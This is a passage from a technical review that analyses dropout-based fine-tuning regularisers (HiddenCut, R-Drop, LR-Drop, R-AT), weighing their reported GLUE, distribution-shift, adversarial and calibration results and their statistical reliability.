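or 2.0 points. The gain is then 1.6 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold of two. Both models read the same reviews, however, and a paired comparison could be more favourable. It would pass the threshold if the models disagreed on no more than about 94 reviews, which requires them to share at least 34 or so of their errors. Plain fine-tuning makes about 91 errors and HiddenCut about 72, so this is quite possible, but only the individual predictions would settle it. The gain on the edited reviews is smaller and less secure.

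On PAWS-QQP, the gain is 21 of 677 question pairs, or about 1.2 standard errors. HiddenCut's accuracy of 41.5 per cent is far below the roughly 69 per cent that a model would get by calling every pair a non-paraphrase. The whole gain could come from HiddenCut giving that answer slightly more often.

HANS has plenty of examples, so the main concern is variation between training runs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between BERT runs. If RoBERTa varies as much and each score comes from one run, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, and the gain of 3.4 is again 1.6 standard errors. The baseline also looks low. In *AD-DROP*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2022) got 69.83 per cent on HANS from a plainly fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, two points more than Chen and colleagues. HiddenCut's 71.2 is only 1.4 points above that baseline, although the two groups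 may have tuned their models differently.

HiddenCut's score of 32.8 per cent on Adversarial NLI is no evidence of useful robustness, since guessing among three equally common labels would give 33.3 per cent. A score below chance isn't surprising on a set written to fool models, but the 1.6-point gain would be almost useless to someone who needs a model to withstand such examples.

All five differences favour HiddenCut, which is some evidence that it helps. The five results aren't independent, though, because both review sets presumably test the same sentiment model, and HANS and Adversarial NLI the same inference model. Taking one test for each of the three tasks gives gains of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors. If the method had no effect, three gains at least this large in combination would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs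 on two of the three tests, and any benefit from more careful tuning. HiddenCut therefore most plausibly gives a real but modest improvement.

The GLUE gains on small tasks are also larger than one lucky run would usually produce. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with five seeds and got averages of 79.1 on RTE (standard deviation 1.7) and 64.3 on CoLA (standard deviation 0.9). HiddenCut's scores are 2.5 and 2.1 standard deviations above these averages. But headline scores tend to overstate a method's performance. For their own method, Yang and colleagues report 84.1 on RTE in their main comparison but an average of 82.5 over five seeds. If HiddenCut's 83.4 is inflated by a similar amount, its lead on RTE is closer to three points than to five.

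### What the ablations leave open

Chen and colleagues varied the cut ratio α, the selection ratio β and the method of choosing spans. Choosing spans by attention worked better than choosing them at random or by other measures of a token's importance. The best settings were 0.1 for α and 0.4 for β. A higher α has the same drawback as a larger cut in Cutoff, while a very low β would repeatedly cut the same few tokens.

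These comparisons use standard development sets, where the strategies can differ only slightly. On SST-2, HiddenCut scored 95.8 and plain fine-tuning 94.8, a difference of about nine sentences. Any strategy that improves on plain fine-tuning but does worse than attention must fall between these two scores. The ablations therefore give little reason to prefer attention to random choice, and they don't show which strategy is best on challenge sets.

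*AD-DROP* also tests this idea. It removes links between pairs of tokens in the attention layers, preferring those that matter most to the current prediction. Yang and colleagues also tried selecting links by attention weight and at random. Averaged over four small GLUE tasks, selection by attention did 0.4 points better than random selection with BERT-base and 0.2 points worse with RoBERTa-base. Selection by gradient, which estimates how strongly each link affects the prediction, usually did better than either. If this result carries over to spans, attention is a poor way to choose what HiddenCut should erase.

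The evidence is stronger for cutting something important. When Yang and colleagues dropped the least influential links on MRPC, the model fitted its training data quickly but did badly on the development set. Dropping the most influential links slowed fitting and reduced overfitting.

The biggest gap in the ablations is that no comparison separates HiddenCut's two changes, the cut and the consistency loss. Part of the gain might come from training the model to make two passes over the same full text agree. Cutoff's ablation suggests that the consistency loss adds little on MNLI, but that result may not hold on HANS or the edited reviews. Three more models would help separate the two effects: one trained with the cut alone, one with two full passes and the consistency loss, and one with plain fine-tuning for twice as long.

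### Does HiddenCut add no computation?

Chen and colleagues present HiddenCut as needing no added computation, which is nearly true of the cut itself. The layer has already calculated its attention weights, and averaging them, picking where the span starts and zeroing a few rows take very little time. Some adversarial training methods, by contrast, must run the model forwards and backwards at least once more to find a harmful change to the input.

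The loss adds computation because it needs predictions from both a full and a cut pass. For Cutoff, Shen and colleagues account for this by counting two forward passes per step instead of one. But they still count only one backward pass, the stage that works out how each weight should change. The loss includes the prediction error on the cut text, so the backward pass has to cover both versions, which takes about twice the computation. A HiddenCut step with one cut pass should therefore take about twice as much computation as a plain step, and more with several cut passes.

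In *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a similar two-pass loss made training take about 50 per cent longer, even though they ran the backward stage on only one of the two passes. They trained a small set of added weights and froze the rest, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly to full fine-tuning, but a second pass still adds training time. The increase is modest for a small classifier, which may train in under an hour, and inference is no slower.

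### Later tests and variants

Later papers sometimes reuse HiddenCut's original scores instead of testing it again. *AD-DROP* lists GLUE averages of 87.83 for HiddenCut and 87.98 for its own method, but Yang and colleagues took the HiddenCut results from the original paper. On unfamiliar data, AD-DROP raised accuracy from 69.83 to 70.49 per cent on HANS and from 47.90 to 51.25 per cent on PAWS-X, a later dataset related to PAWS. The HANS gain is a fifth of the one reported for HiddenCut, though from a higher baseline.

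Wang and colleagues tested HiddenCut again on four GLUE tasks, with most of RoBERTa-large's weights frozen, and found that cutting spans was no better than dropping scattered values in the hidden states. They suggest that cutting a span can erase too much at once, including emotional words and negations, so that the label no longer fits what remains and the few trainable weights can't compensate. They didn't repeat the tests on edited reviews, PAWS-QQP or HANS. Since the original code is public, rerunning those tests with several seeds would be a fairly easy way to check the robustness claims.

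## R-Drop: making two dropout passes agree

R-Drop runs each training example through the model twice, with different units dropped each time, and penalises differences between the two predictions. It removes no input text and can use the same dropout rate as plain fine-tuning. It is meant to narrow the gap between the thinned networks optimised in training and the full network used afterwards. In its original tests, R-Drop raised scores on all eight GLUE tasks. But two thinned networks can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement alone doesn't make a model robust.

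### The procedure and the loss

A training step works as follows.

1. Put every example into the batch twice.
2. Run the doubled batch with dropout on. Each copy gets its own random mask, so the model makes two predictions, P₁ and P₂.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy for both predictions.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between them.
5. Update the weights using both copies.

At inference the model runs once with dropout off, so it is no slower than a plainly fine-tuned one. If y is the correct label, the loss for one example is

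Loss = −ln P₁(y) − ln P₂(y) + α · ½ [KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁)]

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in Cutoff's consistency loss, the sum of P(k) ln(P(k) / Q(k)) over the labels k. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value, and R-Drop averages the two directions. Both masks come from the same random process, so either direction alone would give the same penalty on average over many steps. Using both mainly reduces noise.

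R-Drop depends on dropout being active. With a drop rate of zero, the two predictions are identical and the penalty disappears.

### How alpha changes the loss

Suppose a two-label classifier predicts (0.9, 0.1) with one dropout mask and (0.7, 0.3) with the other, and the first label is correct. The cross-entropy terms are 0.105 and 0.357, and sum to 0.462. The KL divergence is 0.116 in one direction and 0.154 in the other, so the average is 0.135.

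| α | Penalty | Total loss | Penalty's share | Where Liang and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.476 | 3% | Tried on GLUE |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.530 | 13% | MNLI, QQP, CoLA |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.597 | 23% | The other five GLUE tasks |
| 5 | 0.675 | 1.137 | 59% | Translation |

As with Cutoff, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, so training with a large α can make it less sure of correct answers. In this example, once α exceeds about 0.62, lowering the 0.9 slightly reduces the total loss, because the penalty falls by more than the cross-entropy rises.

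Loss weights don't transfer between R-Drop and the consistency losses in Cutoff and HiddenCut. For these two predictions, their JS term would be 0.032, about a quarter of R-Drop's penalty. Some R-Drop code also averages the two cross-entropy terms instead of adding them, which doubles the effective α.

### Comparing probabilities instead of scores

The idea of comparing two dropout passes is older than R-Drop. Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*, trained recurrent language models with two masks and penalised the squared difference between the scores that go into the softmax. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sets of scores, the average penalty over random masks is

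E‖s₁ − s₂‖² = 2 Σ_k Var(s_k)

Making the passes agree is therefore the same as reducing how much each score varies from mask to mask. The method lowered test perplexity from 57.3 to 56.8 on one standard text dataset and from 65.8 to 64.1 on another.

Liang and colleagues argue that a penalty on scores is too far removed from the training objective, which depends on probabilities. In a two-label model, moving a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a larger change in scores than moving it from 0.5 to 0.9, so a squared penalty on scores is larger when two passes give 0.9 and 0.99 than when they give 0.5 and 0.9. The second disagreement matters much more to the prediction, and R-Drop's penalty is 0.44 for it and 0.11 for the first. In their German-to-English translation test, ordinary training scored 34.78 BLEU, fraternal dropout 35.04 and R-Drop 37.25.

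### The bound for a linear model

R-Drop addresses the mismatch between thinned networks and the full network, but it compares thinned networks only with each other. Ma and colleagues penalised the mismatch directly in 2016. Żołna and colleagues proved that if every thinned network is close to the full network, the thinned networks are also close to each other. R-Drop relies on the converse, that thinned networks close to each other are also close to the full network, which doesn't follow from their result.

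Liang and colleagues offer a proof of the reverse for a linear model with normalised weights and a softmax output. If the average KL divergence between thinned networks is at most ε, then

|L_full − L_thinned| ≤ c√ε

where L_full is the full network's loss, L_thinned is the average loss of the thinned networks, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply the softmax responds to changes in its input. Because of the square root, reducing ε to a quarter, say from 0.135 to 0.034, only halves the limit on the gap.

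The result does not give a guarantee for BERT, which has many non-linear layers. The proof applies dropout to the output scores, whereas BERT's dropout removes units inside the network. It also assumes that the probabilities determine the scores, but adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nobody has calculated c for a real model, so the bound gives no numerical limit on the gap.

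Even a perfect version of the bound would not cover shifted inputs, because both losses are averages over the training examples. If those examples are film reviews, the bound limits the difference between the two losses on film reviews, and both could be much higher on restaurant reviews.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Like Cutoff's consistency loss, the penalty does not depend on the correct label. If both passes produce the same distribution and give the correct label a probability of only 0.2, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy terms penalise the mistake. Those terms can't penalise mistakes on kinds of text that are missing from the training data.

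R-Drop also leaves the word "not" in both copies of a review, so a sentiment classifier that treats "not" as a sign of a bad review can make the same mistake under every mask. R-Drop might even favour this shortcut if many units encode it, because the shortcut would then remain available under almost any mask.

As with LayerDrop, R-Drop may also have some benefit, because predictions that barely change when dropout removes units may also be steadier on reworded sentences. Determining which effect is stronger requires measuring accuracy on shifted and adversarial text.

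### Results on GLUE

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on the GLUE tasks and reported development-set scores. In QQP, the model labels whether two questions are duplicates. In STS-B, it predicts a number for how similar two sentences are, so R-Drop penalises the difference between the numbers from the two dropout passes.

| Task | BERT-base | With R-Drop | RoBERTa-large | With R-Drop |
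|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.8 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| MRPC | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| QNLI | 90.8 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 68.2 | 71.1 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| STS-B | 89.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| CoLA | 62.3 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 82.85 | 84.06 | 88.93 | 89.73 |

All 16 comparisons favour R-Drop. Liang and colleagues also plotted BERT's results for different seeds and found consistent improvements, so a single lucky run probably doesn't explain the gain. Tuning could still account for part of it. They chose α, the learning rate and the batch size for each task, while the RoBERTa-large baseline seems to come from earlier work, because its scores on MNLI, MRPC, QNLI and SST-2 are identical to those of plain RoBERTa in the LayerDrop paper.

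The paper's own test of α suggests that the choice matters. The table sets those results beside the plain BERT-base scores.

| Task | Plain | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 85.3 | 84.30 | 86.03 | 86.51 | 85.78 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.54 | 92.77 | 93.02 | 92.43 |
| MNLI | 83.8 | 84.20 | 84.48 | 83.44 | 82.27 |
| QNLI | 90.8 | 91.21 | 91.92 | 92.01 | 91.12 |

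Liang and colleagues call a weight of 1.0 a good choice for most tasks, but on MNLI it scored below plain fine-tuning, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the score by another 1.2 points. They suggest the best weight depends on how easily the model overfits. The MNLI result is consistent with this, since MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples leave less overfitting to prevent.

The best MNLI score in this test, 84.48, is also a point below the 85.5 in the main results. Different seeds or settings may explain this, but the gap means the gain on MNLI could be 0.7 points instead of 1.7. A gain of 0.7 is about two standard errors for a comparison of single runs, given the variation that Zhou, Nie and colleagues measured between BERT runs on MNLI.

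### Does extra computation explain the gain?

The KL penalty accounted for about nine tenths of R-Drop's gain when Liang and colleagues tested it on German-to-English translation. Because R-Drop processes twice as many texts per step, they also tried ordinary training with a doubled batch. This raised the score only from 34.64 to 34.93 BLEU, compared with 37.25 for R-Drop. Running two dropout passes without the KL penalty also gave 34.93.

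Their claim that R-Drop adds negligible training time is based on comparing it with the doubled batch, which took about 9 milliseconds per step against 10 for R-Drop. R-Drop adds much more time compared with ordinary training on the original batch. They also halved R-Drop's batch to compare the methods by training time. R-Drop was behind after 60 minutes, at 33.61 BLEU against 34.18. It was ahead after 90 minutes, at 34.91 against 34.54, and reached 36.39 after 300.

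R-Drop also did better than a combination of six ordinary models. Liang and colleagues trained the six with different seeds and averaged their predictions, which gave a score of 36.92 but takes six times the computation at inference. Adding a third dropout pass to R-Drop during training barely raised its score, to 37.30.

These controls don't settle the question for fine-tuning, because Liang and colleagues ran them only on translation models trained from random weights. Those models used a dropout rate of 0.3 and an α of 5, while the GLUE models used 0.1 and an α of 0.5 or 1. With fewer units dropped, the two passes probably differ less, so the penalty has less to correct. A simple test, still missing, would be to fine-tune BERT with two passes and no penalty and compare the result with R-Drop.

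R-Drop's penalty seems to have a small effect, judging by the closest evidence from a pretrained encoder. Wang and colleagues combined the penalty with another dropout method while training a small set of added weights in RoBERTa-large. The average score over four GLUE tasks rose from 91.78 to 92.01. The largest gain was 0.4 points on RTE, where the reported spread in scores was 0.9 points without the penalty and 1.6 with it.

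### LR-Drop: agreement in every layer

R-Drop compares only the final predictions, so the two passes can reach the same answer through very different hidden states. Ni, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models*, extended the penalty to the inside of the network. Their method, LR-Drop, uses the loss

Loss = CE + α · HS + β · ATT + γ · KL

CE is the cross-entropy of both passes, and KL is R-Drop's two-way penalty. HS is the mean squared difference between the two passes' hidden states, and ATT is the same for their attention weights. HS and ATT apply in every layer.

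LR-Drop averaged 84.55 on GLUE with BERT-base and 90.41 with RoBERTa-large, 0.49 and 0.68 points more than R-Drop. With ELECTRA-large, it scored 90.68, against 90.03 for R-Drop and 89.46 for plain fine-tuning. When Ni, Yang and colleagues removed one penalty at a time from the BERT-base version, the average fell to 84.21 without the hidden-state term, 84.30 without the attention term and 84.26 without the KL term on the predictions. Penalising disagreement only in the hidden states and attention therefore did about as well as R-Drop.

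LR-Drop's lead over R-Drop is less certain than the scores suggest. The R-Drop scores for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large exactly match those Liang and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from new runs. LR-Drop also had a wider search, with four possible values for each of three weights, or 64 combinations per task, while Liang and colleagues tried three values of α. Averaging each LR-Drop score over five runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the advantage of the wider search.

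Ni, Yang and colleagues also report gains on small training sets, but the baseline is doubtful. With 1,000 examples from SST-2, BERT scored 53.10 per cent without LR-Drop, barely better than guessing between two labels, and 55.04 with it. A pretrained BERT should learn far more from 1,000 film review sentences, so something other than overfitting probably limited both models.

The LR-Drop paper includes no tests on shifted or adversarial text. LR-Drop's stricter penalty doesn't address shortcuts any better than R-Drop's, since two passes can have matching hidden states and attention patterns while relying on the same misleading word.

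### Adding adversarial training

A different extension changes the input as well as the mask. Ni, Li and Kao (2022), in *R-AT*, first run the original text through the model and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors. They then add a small change in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here ε is the size of the change, not the limit in R-Drop's bound. The altered vectors go through the model twice with different dropout masks, and R-Drop's penalty reduces the difference between the two predictions. The loss also includes cross-entropy on the original and altered inputs, so each step takes three forward passes, compared with two in R-Drop.

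On the GLUE test sets, R-AT raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.6 and RoBERTa-large from 88.1 to 88.6. FreeLB, an adversarial training method without the agreement penalty, reached 79.4 and 88.4, only 0.2 points below R-AT on each model.

Ni, Li and Kao also compared R-AT with R-Drop on models without pretraining. The table gives average accuracy over four classification datasets for a recurrent network (BiLSTM), a convolutional network (TextCNN) and a recurrent network with attention (TextHAN).

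| Model | Dropout only | R-Drop | Adversarial training | R-AT without KL | R-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.68 | 71.20 | 71.31 | 71.60 | 72.95 |
| TextCNN | 72.15 | 72.39 | 72.44 | 72.82 | 73.14 |
| TextHAN | 73.40 | 73.35 | 73.68 | 73.96 | 74.52 |

R-Drop added at most 0.5 points and slightly lowered TextHAN's average. The same penalty helped more when the inputs were altered, adding between 0.3 and 1.4 points to R-AT. One plausible reason is that altered inputs produce less certain predictions, which vary more from one dropout mask to another.

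Despite its name, R-AT hasn't been shown to help against adversarial text, since all these scores are for ordinary test data. The changes it makes to word vectors usually don't correspond to any real word, whereas an attacker has to replace one real word with another.

### Use and criticism since 2025

R-Drop had mixed results in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026), which fine-tuned XLM-R-large, a multilingual encoder, to find names, addresses and other personal information. R-Drop raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.6 points on a test in seven languages. With a later training recipe and a test in 20 languages, it lowered F1 by 0.5 points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 0.8), and Graehl left it out of that recipe.

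Graehl may have set the penalty's weight too high. Graehl averaged the two cross-entropy terms and used a weight of 1.0, which corresponds to an α of at least 2 in the original formula. In the test of α, 1.5 was already worse than 1.0 on all four GLUE tasks. The reversal still shows that a gain from R-Drop may disappear when other parts of the training recipe change.

Other recent methods use the penalty but change what it compares. *AttentionDrop* (2025) includes a version that disturbs the attention pattern differently in two passes and penalises the difference between their predictions, which doubles the computation and memory. It applies the cross-entropy loss to only one pass, although Żołna and colleagues found that recurrent models learned significantly faster with that loss on both. *CD-LoRA* (2026) includes an optional R-Drop term for fine-tuning Qwen2.5 generative models with adapters,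 which are small sets of added weights. This term compares the adapters' internal representations instead of the output probabilities.

Newer models may need dropout switched back on for R-Drop to have any effect. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, BERT and Pythia models pretrained without dropout were the most capable, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. Adding it during fine-tuning seems feasible. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that this generally improved GLUE scores for encoders built from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, but that rates above 0.1 lowered them. A rate of 0.1 is therefore a sensible starting point for R-Drop on such a model, and a suitable baseline would be fine-tuning with the same dropout rate but without R-Drop's penalty.

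## The methods compared on the same robustness tests

The papers that introduced these methods used different models, data and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues ran the same tests on word dropout, HiddenCut and R-Drop, which they used as baselines for their own method, RoAST. All three slightly raised accuracy on ordinary test data and raised adversarial accuracy by about two to four points. None raised average accuracy under distribution shift, and word dropout lowered it on both tasks. Most of the adversarial gains come from examples made to fool a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

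### How the comparison worked

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 for sentiment and on MNLI for inference, with three seeds per method and ten passes over the data. They then tested the models without further training.

| Measure | Models trained on SST-2 | Models trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | SST-2 validation set | Two MNLI validation sets |
| Shift accuracy | Yelp, Amazon and IMDB reviews, edited IMDB reviews, lines of poetry | HANS, QNLI and five other inference sets |
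| Adversarial accuracy | Two TextFooler sets, two rounds of DynaSent, AdvGLUE | Four TextFooler sets, three rounds of Adversarial NLI, two AdvGLUE sets |
| Calibration (ECE) | Average over all 11 sets above | Average over all 18 sets above |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | Six foreign datasets | Five foreign datasets |

DynaSent is a sentiment dataset similar to Adversarial NLI. Over several rounds, people helped to find sentences that a classifier got wrong. The shift measure mixes new domains with challenge sets such as HANS and the edited reviews. Each average gives every dataset equal weight, so 359 lines of poetry count as much as 100,000 Amazon reviews.

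This study's word dropout combined word deletion with the training setup it also used for HiddenCut, which runs a full pass and a disturbed pass over each text, as Cutoff does. The training loss included cross-entropy on both passes and a consistency loss of λ · [KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)], where P and Q are the predictions from the two passes. R-Drop averages the two KL terms instead of adding them, so a λ of 0.5 gives them the same weight as an R-Drop α of 1.

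Kim and colleagues tried three values of λ (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), three word drop rates (0.05, 0.1 and 0.15) and three HiddenCut ratios (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), and chose among them using the validation sets. They don't list R-Drop's settings. Because they also report in-distribution accuracy on the validation sets, that score, unlike the other four measures, slightly favours methods with more settings to choose from.

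Plain fine-tuning used less computation than the other methods because it ran each text through the model once per epoch instead of twice. More training might not have helped. When Kim and colleagues trained a plain sentiment model for 20 epochs at a constant learning rate, it did worse on all five measures than after the usual ten.

Kim and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because RoAST, which came first overall on both tasks, was their own method. They searched up to 54 combinations of settings for RoAST, against nine each for word dropout and HiddenCut. The larger search could inflate RoAST's lead, but it doesn't obviously favour any of the three dropout-style methods over the others. The study didn't include DropHead or LayerDrop.

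### Results on the five measures

The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations. A dagger marks a result that differs from plain fine-tuning by more than the sum of the two standard deviations. Lower ECE is better.

| Task and measure | Plain | Word dropout | R-Drop | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, in-distribution | 96.29 ± 0.14 | 96.44 ± 0.03 | 96.44 ± 0.19 | 96.67 ± 0.34 |
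| SST-2, shift | 91.79 ± 0.13 | 89.95 ± 0.70 † | 91.75 ± 0.21 | 91.14 ± 0.20 † |
| SST-2, adversarial | 66.30 ± 2.14 | 69.46 ± 0.69 † | 69.00 ± 1.52 | 70.32 ± 0.78 † |
| SST-2, ECE | 7.11 ± 0.82 | 7.33 ± 0.78 | 6.05 ± 0.87 | 5.47 ± 0.43 † |
| SST-2, AUROC | 86.72 ± 3.60 | 87.57 ± 1.91 | 89.19 ± 1.20 | 89.91 ± 0.38 |
| MNLI, in-distribution | 89.97 ± 0.04 | 90.35 ± 0.17 † | 90.64 ± 0.03 † | 90.48 ± 0.18 † |
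| MNLI, shift | 64.31 ± 0.58 | 63.20 ± 0.44 † | 62.74 ± 0.13 † | 63.84 ± 0.26 |
| MNLI, adversarial | 48.60 ± 1.31 | 52.45 ± 0.78 † | 51.24 ± 0.90 † | 50.43 ± 0.12 † |
| MNLI, ECE | 12.64 ± 0.79 | 12.17 ± 0.04 | 11.73 ± 0.32 | 11.83 ± 0.26 |
| MNLI, AUROC | 92.09 ± 2.26 | 87.97 ± 1.40 † | 91.89 ± 0.47 | 91.64 ± 0.39 |

Fourteen of the 30 differences pass this rough test. The test is lenient with only three seeds, and at least four of the 14 would fail an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level: word dropout's adversarial gain on SST-2, its losses in shift accuracy and AUROC on MNLI, and HiddenCut's adversarial gain on MNLI.

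R-Drop's gain of 0.67 points on ordinary MNLI data is the best-supported result in the table, because Liang and colleagues found a gain of 0.7 with the same pretrained model. But the same R-Drop models did 1.57 points worse on the shifted inference sets, a loss that a developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would have missed. On SST-2, the in-distribution gains are too small to matter, because 0.15 points is about one sentence out of 872.

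### Where the shift losses come from

The average losses for word dropout and HiddenCut come mostly from one or two datasets. On SST-2, word dropout lost only 0.1 to 0.4 points on ordinary reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, but 2.7 on the edited film reviews and 5.7 on poetry, which together account for about nine tenths of the fall in its average. Two thirds of HiddenCut's loss comes from poetry, where it lost 2.2 points, or eight lines. R-Drop stayed within 0.3 points of plain fine-tuning on all five sets.

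All three methods therefore make little difference for someone who classifies product reviews. Word dropout's loss on the edited reviews is a better reason for concern, since it is well outside the variation between seeds and the set has 2,440 examples. The loss also fits the way the method works, because word dropout trains a model to keep its answer when a few words disappear, and in these reviews a few changed words reverse the sentiment.

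On the inference task, one dataset dominates. All three methods lost between 5.5 and 5.8 points on QNLI.

| Change in shift accuracy, models trained on MNLI | All seven sets | Without QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Word dropout | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| R-Drop | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| HiddenCut | −0.5 | +0.4 |

QNLI is a strange test for a model trained on MNLI, because it pairs sentences with questions, and a sentence can't imply a question. Plain fine-tuning scored 60 per cent on it and the three methods about 55, where guessing at random would score 50. The plain models' scores also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Without QNLI, HiddenCut has a small gain over plain fine-tuning, while R-Drop still has a loss and scores lower on five of the remaining six sets.

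The methods don't differ clearly on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts. Word dropout and HiddenCut gained about one point each and R-Drop lost 0.9, all within the variation between seeds. Kim and colleagues give only overall HANS scores, so scores on the half of the set where the shortcuts fail could have changed by more.

### Adversarial gains and the TextFooler sets

Kim and colleagues tested the models on fixed collections of texts rather than attacking each model separately. The collections included texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a plainly fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa. The next table splits the adversarial results by which of these two models the texts were meant to fool, and gives the average change from plain fine-tuning in points.

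| Task and method | TextFooler against BERT | TextFooler against RoBERTa | All other adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word dropout | +4.3 | +14.6 | −1.0 |
| SST-2, R-Drop | +2.5 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| SST-2, HiddenCut | +5.1 | +15.0 | 0.0 |
| MNLI, word dropout | +4.2 | +8.2 | +2.0 |
| MNLI, R-Drop | +4.0 | +9.8 | −0.8 |
| MNLI, HiddenCut | +2.0 | +5.2 | +0.4 |

The gains are largest on the examples made to fool RoBERTa, as expected when the baseline closely resembles that model. On the sentiment version of this set, all 13 alternatives in the study scored 7 to 21 points higher than plain fine-tuning. They include methods as different as adding noise to the weights and training the output layer first.

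The gains on examples made against BERT are better evidence, because BERT is a different pretrained model. These gains are smaller, at two to five points, but most exceed the variation between seeds. TextFooler swaps individual words, and a model trained with words or hidden states missing may well depend less on any single word. But plain RoBERTa may also share more mistakes with plain BERT than regularised RoBERTa does, which could explain some of the gains.

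The benefit on SST-2 disappears on the sentences that people wrote or checked. Word dropout scored 1.9 points lower than plain fine-tuning on the first round of DynaSent and 1.3 lower on the second. Its two-point gain on the other MNLI sets comes mostly from one AdvGLUE set of 121 pairs, where it got about nine more right than plain fine-tuning did. R-Drop's loss on those MNLI sets comes from a different AdvGLUE set of 162 pairs, where it got about ten more wrong. On Adversarial NLI, no method differed from plain fine-tuning by more than two points in any round.

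These results give a modest reason to try one of the methods against automatic word swaps, but much less reason to try one against text that people rewrite by hand.

### Calibration on new data

HiddenCut lowered the average ECE on the sentiment task from 7.11 with plain fine-tuning to 5.47, but about 85 per cent of that reduction comes from the TextFooler set made against RoBERTa. On that set, plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 19.7 and HiddenCut 4.4. Without that set, the average falls only from 5.8 to 5.6.

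On the five shifted sentiment sets, calibration was worse on average with the regularisers than with plain fine-tuning. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.0 for plain fine-tuning, 5.2 for R-Drop, 6.2 for HiddenCut and 8.6 for word dropout. Word dropout raised the ECE from 3.7 to 9.8 on IMDB reviews, where the models were about 89 per cent accurate, but lowered it from 13.6 to 5.0 on AdvGLUE, where they were about 57 per cent accurate.

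A plausible explanation is that word dropout makes a model less confident in general. Training with missing words, and with a penalty for disagreement between the two passes, would have this effect. Lower confidence improves calibration on texts the model often gets wrong and harms it on texts it usually gets right. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the published scores can't confirm this explanation, but a plot of confidence against accuracy could.

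If low-confidence cases go to a person to check, a sentiment model trained with word dropout could send far too many reviews that it classified correctly, even though its average ECE is almost the same as a plain model's. On MNLI, all three methods lowered the average ECE by 0.5 to 0.9 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

### The composite score

Kim and colleagues also combine the five measures into one number. For each measure, they calculate how much of the distance between plain fine-tuning and a perfect score a method covers:

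Δ = (score − plain score) / (perfect score − plain score)

A perfect score is 100 for the accuracies and AUROC, and 0 for ECE. The composite is the average of the five results. The table shows this calculation for R-Drop on SST-2 and word dropout on MNLI.

| Measure | R-Drop on SST-2 | Word dropout on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.15 / 3.71 = 4.0% | 0.38 / 10.03 = 3.8% |
| Shift accuracy | −0.04 / 8.21 = −0.5% | −1.11 / 35.69 = −3.1% |
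| Adversarial accuracy | 2.70 / 33.70 = 8.0% | 3.85 / 51.40 = 7.5% |
| ECE | 1.06 / 7.11 = 14.9% | 0.47 / 12.64 = 3.7% |
| AUROC | 2.47 / 13.28 = 18.6% | −4.12 / 7.91 = −52.1% |
| Average | 9.0% | −8.0% |

The paper gives 9.02 and −8.15, and the small differences presumably come from rounding. R-Drop's composite of 9 per cent is less certain than it looks, because three quarters of it comes from ECE and AUROC, and neither improved by more than the variation between seeds.

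Word dropout's composite on MNLI is negative almost entirely because of AUROC. Without AUROC, its average would be +3.0 per cent, close to R-Drop's 3.7 and HiddenCut's 3.4. AUROC fell mainly on two of the five foreign datasets, from 85.7 to 75.0 on posts from internet newsgroups and from 84.1 to 75.4 on pairs of Quora questions. It rose slightly on image captions and film review sentences. Whether the fall in AUROC matters depends on what kinds of foreign text the model will receive and whether anyone uses its confidence to reject such text.

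The formula gives more weight to a measure when the baseline's score on it is close to perfect. On MNLI, one point of AUROC counts 4.5 times as much as one point of shift accuracy. On SST-2, one point of in-distribution accuracy (about nine sentences) counts as much as nine points of adversarial accuracy. The weights depend only on the baseline's scores, not on how much each kind of error matters to a user.

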